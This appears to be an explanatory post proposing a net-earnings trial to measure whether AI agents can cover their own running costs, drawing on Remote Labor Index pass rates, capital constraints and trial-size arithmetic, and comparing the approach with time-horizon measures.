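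A new account has no reputation. The freelancers who supplied work for the Remote Labor Index had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork. Newcomers have traditionally started with entry-level work, but according to Huxiu, entry-level work fell from nearly 15% of projects in 2024 to less than 9% in 2025.

An agent that fails four clients out of five would also collect bad reviews quickly. It could check its work and deliver only what it thinks is good, but agents aren't yet reliable at this. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the Remote Labor Index passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. Even if the judge passed every project the humans passed, about two thirds of the work it approved would disappoint the client.

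Capital limits how many times an agent can try. An agent with $300 that spends $50 on each freelance project can afford six attempts. At Opus 4.8's pass rate of 8.3%, the agent would run out of money before its first success about 59% of the time. The same $300 would cover 50 attempts at small jobs that cost $6 each to try, so an agent with little money has a strong reason to start with short work.

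### Measuring net earnings instead

A more direct test would give an agent a business or a starting sum and measure what it earns over a fixed period:

net earnings = revenue after refunds − running costs − value of what people supplied

Suppose an agent takes in $3,000 in six months and spends $2,000 on its model, hosting and fees, and a person spends 10 hours fixing its accounts. Its profit is $1,000 before counting that help and $500 after, if the person's time is worth $50 an hour.

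Before the trial starts, researchers need to decide how much money the agent begins with, who opens the accounts, when people may step in, and which sales count. They should also report income from spam or fraud separately.

Some existing tests come close to measuring whether an agent can cover its costs. Andon Labs ranked its 15 online businesses by profit, but over only 77 hours. The Remote Labor Index reports dollars earned, but it uses the price a professional charged and leaves out the agent's costs and the work of winning the job. If competition pushed prices down toward the cost of running the model, an agent would earn much less than that figure.

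A proper trial would need many agents, because most businesses fail. If each agent had a 20% chance of covering its costs for six months, every agent in a group of five would fail about a third of the time, compared with about 1% of the time for a group of 20. Running 20 agents for two hours a day on a mid-priced model would cost roughly $24,000 to $48,000 over six months, plus starting capital and the staff to monitor them. An AI company or a government institute could easily afford this.

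| What happens | Time horizon compared with a business's hours | Net earnings over six months |
|---|---|---|
| An agent lives on one-hour jobs | Misses it | Catches it |
| One launch in 20 succeeds | Misses it | Catches it if there are enough agents or launches |
| A capable agent can't open a payment account | Gives a warning, perhaps too early | Shows no income, and misses the ability |
| Thousands of copies enter the same market | Misses the effect on prices | Misses it unless the trial includes many copies |
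| Model prices halve | Doesn't change | Rises |
| Agents are a year away from covering their costs | Gives an estimated date | Shows a loss, but no date |

Net earnings also depend on luck and on the market during those six months, while METR can rerun the same software tasks on every new model. The main weakness of an earnings test is that a profit comes too late to serve as a warning. Researchers could get earlier warning by repeating the trial with each new generation of models and checking whether the average loss shrinks. The loss could also shrink without any gain in skill, for example if tokens get cheaper or a payment company starts accepting agents, but those changes would bring self-funding closer too.
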